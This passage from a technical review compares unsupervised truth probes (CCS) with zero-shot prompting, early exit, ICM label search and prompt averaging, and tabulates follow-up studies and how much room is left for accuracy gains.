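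$$P_\ell(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the vectors $u_w$ that the model uses to score each token. For a yes-no question, the calibrated answer is "Yes" when

$$(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^\top \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell) > \gamma.$$

The direction comes from the model's vocabulary, as with the adapted baseline for DeBERTa in the previous section. The method needs no contrast pairs or training, and it has no sign ambiguity because the direction already distinguishes "Yes" from "No". At the last layer, it is identical to ordinary zero-shot prompting.

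Halawi and colleagues found that early exit, which switches off a model's later layers, helps when the examples in the prompt are wrong. The table shows mean calibrated accuracies, in per cent, for three autoregressive models released between 2019 and 2022. The "early" columns show results with all layers switched off after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, early | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, early |
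|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the only clear change is GPT-J's 10.3-point improvement with wrong examples. GPT-J's accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. Most of the divergence came from the late attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off only these heads gave 47.6% accuracy, almost the same as removing the late layers entirely. Some of these heads copy labels from the earlier examples.

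*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) supports the main finding. On most of its datasets, early exit beat the full model when the prompt contained harmful context, and with some settings it did so without significantly reducing accuracy on helpful context.

The original 4-point gain comes from ordinary prompts, which contain no wrong examples for the late layers to copy. The results with correct examples are closer to that case, and early exit made no clear difference in them. Choosing the layer is also difficult, because Halawi and colleagues located the point of divergence by comparing accuracies, which requires labels.

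Bashkansky and colleagues made the comparison we need by adding early-exit baselines to the original CCS experiments, but their abstract doesn't report accuracies or which method did better.

Even a win for early exit on GPT-J would explain only part of the 4 points. If it matched CCS there, GPT-J's gain would fall to zero and the five-model mean to

$$\frac{20.1 - 5.7}{5} \approx 2.9.$$

Most of the rest comes from T5, where CCS used the encoder's states. The logit lens doesn't apply directly to an encoder, because encoder states must pass through the decoder before the model converts them into output words.

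### Can a model write its own worked examples?

Few-shot prompting needs labels, but a model can produce its own. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) generate labels with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the label-searching algorithm mentioned in the section on autoregressive models.

For a set of questions $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, ICM tries to maximise

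$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled questions}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The first term is high if the model can predict each label when shown the others as worked examples. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. Without this penalty, giving every question the same label could score well. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

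Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few randomly labelled questions, typically eight. It then picks another question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises, and sometimes even if $U$ falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some changes that lower $U$ helps the search escape from a bad start.

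The theorem about arbitrary properties, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, doesn't apply to ICM in the same way, because labels based on such a property would score poorly unless the model could infer the rule from examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating coherence as a preference for labels that have a short description according to the pretrained model, which discourages arbitrary labellings.

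ICM could still pick a misleading rule if that rule is prominent in the model. It also fails when the right rule isn't prominent. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with an unusually strong zero-shot baseline, which used a highly optimised prompt to make a pretrained model behave like an assistant. They also compared it with commercial chat models, and with many-shot prompting or fine-tuning with correct labels. They used Llama 3 8B for GSM8K, and Llama 3 70B for TruthfulQA and Alpaca, a dataset for comparing the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies. Even with the optimised prompt, zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing. ICM clearly beat the chat models, and on TruthfulQA and GSM8K it matched the methods that used correct labels.

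CCS is not one of the four baselines in the main ICM experiments, so we can't say that ICM beats it. But the result suggests that probes could still improve on zero-shot prompting in newer models. In *CCS on compound sentences*, probes on Llama 3 70B were about 76% accurate on simple statements from TruthfulQA. If the optimised zero-shot prompt was close to 50% on a comparable set, the probe's lead would be far larger than 4 points. The two studies prepared their questions differently, so this is only a reason to run the comparison. ICM's much higher accuracy using the model's own output probabilities also suggests that zero-shot prompting can be too weak a standard.

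### What if we average the answers over several prompts?

The original study averaged accuracies over templates but didn't combine the model's answers to the same question in different wordings. Combining them needs no labels and can cancel errors that depend on the wording.

Averaging can help the probe too. EleutherAI always averaged its probes' scores over paraphrases and over the two members of each pair, and reported that this had a large effect on performance. A fair comparison would average both the probe's scores and the zero-shot scores.

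A simple model shows why we can't predict who would benefit more. Suppose the score of question $i$ in wording $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = s_i m + c_i + e_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, $c_i$ is an error that all wordings share, and $e_{ij}$ is an error specific to one wording. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the accuracy after averaging over $k$ wordings is

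$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. We can start from the published means of 67.2% and 71.2% and average over nine wordings.

| Share of error variance specific to the wording | Zero-shot | CCS | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 67.2 | 71.2 | 4.0 |
| Half for both methods | 72.5 | 77.3 | 4.8 |
| Half for zero-shot, a quarter for CCS | 72.5 | 73.7 | 1.2 |

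CCS's lead can grow or shrink, depending on how much of each method's error comes from prompt wording. If only the zero-shot scores were averaged, the baseline in this example would overtake CCS. The original paper doesn't report how often each method changed its answer to the same question between templates, so we can't tell which case applies.

### Do better-trained models or written reasoning close the gap?

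The gain over zero-shot prompting is small on UnifiedQA and negative on T0. This is weak evidence that training a model to answer prompts closes the gap, but neither model is a modern instruction-tuned chat model.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and better ways of using their outputs. Their 11 models had up to 14 billion parameters and included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. One output-based measure, P(True), uses the probability the model gives to its answer being true when asked. Another, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree.

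On TruthfulQA, supervised probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 and clearly beat both measures. On standard question answering, the probes only tied with them. An unsupervised linear probe therefore has little chance of beating a good output-based measure on ordinary questions, since a similar probe trained with labels couldn't. The TruthfulQA result fits the idea that probes help most where a model repeats common misconceptions.

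Cho and colleagues list CCS among their unsupervised baselines and report that unsupervised features reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. That is much weaker than the 76% accuracy on Llama 3 70B. The larger model and the way each study built and scored its pairs may each explain part of the difference. With only 25 labelled examples, a simple supervised method on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.76 with 100. So someone who can label a few dozen questions may gain more from labelling them than from choosing between CCS and zero-shot prompting.

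Written reasoning is a harder baseline for a probe to match, because a model that reasons step by step can write down intermediate results and use them later, while CCS reads one hidden state after a single pass through the text. Burns and colleagues mention step-by-step prompting as a way to improve on plain zero-shot answers, but they did not test it, because improving zero-shot accuracy wasn't their goal. The maths test by Canavan and colleagues also excluded written reasoning.

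We could let the model reason first and then apply the probe to each possible answer. But the reasoning would usually state a conclusion, and the probe might only detect whether an answer matched that conclusion. Such a probe would be about as accurate as the model's own answers and would make the same mistakes.

### Which follow-up studies measured the model's own answers?

Half of the main follow-up studies did not rerun zero-shot prompting or a substitute for it, so they provide evidence only about the probe. The table leaves out ICM because it isn't a probe and Wen and colleagues' main experiments don't include CCS.

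| Study | Models | Data | Zero-shot rerun? | Who won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and Baker | RoBERTa | IMDB, Amazon | Yes, with no calibration described | CCS, by 4.0 and 9.5 points |
| *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* | UnifiedQA, GPT-J | Original datasets that were easy for a supervised probe | No | Not tested |
| Bashkansky and colleagues | Includes GPT-J | Original experiments | Early-exit baselines added | Not stated in the abstract |
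| *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* | UnifiedQA, DeBERTa, GPT-Neo | Five datasets | No | Not tested |
| *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* | Chinchilla-70B, T5, T5-FLAN-XXL | IMDB, BoolQ, DBpedia-14, TruthfulQA | No | Not tested |
| Mallen and colleagues | Eight models fine-tuned to make errors | 12 datasets | A probe stood in for the wrong output | CCS, but only narrowly with mixed training data |
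| EleutherAI | The same fine-tuned models | 12 datasets | No | Not tested |
| Laurito and colleagues | Mistral-7B | CommonClaim | Yes, with no calibration mentioned | CCS, by 2.3 points on average, but it lost with one of three prompts |
| Schouten and Bloem | Llama-2-7b | Nine datasets | No | Not tested |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | 16 models, including Llama 3 8B | Safe and harmful statements | No | Not tested |
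| Canavan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | GSM8K, Ctrl-Z, LIAR | Yes | No general winner |
| Cho and colleagues | 11 models up to 14B | TruthfulQA and other question sets | Other output-based measures | Supervised probes on TruthfulQA, a tie on standard questions |

Some of these studies left out zero-shot prompting for good reason. Roger, for example, wanted to know how well CCS picks out a good probe, and he thought zero-shot accuracy measured something slightly different.

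Only Byun and Baker, Laurito and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues compared CCS directly with ordinary zero-shot answers on ordinary questions. None of the three comparisons covers all ten original datasets.

### How much room is left for a gain?

A better baseline leaves fewer errors for a probe to correct, so it helps to express the original gain as a share of the baseline's errors. Calibrated zero-shot prompting got 32.8% of the questions wrong on average, and the gain of 4.0 points removed about 12% of those errors. The share was 31% for T5, 13% for GPT-J and 9% for both DeBERTa and UnifiedQA.

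Suppose a stronger model answers 95% of the same questions correctly when prompted. No probe could then gain more than 5 points, and one that removed 9% of the errors would gain less than half a point. With the original 3,800 test questions, the standard error of the difference would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{3800}} \approx 0.005,$$

or 0.5 points, if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The original datasets would then be too easy to show whether the gain had survived. Questions that the model often gets wrong, like many of those in TruthfulQA, would make a better test.
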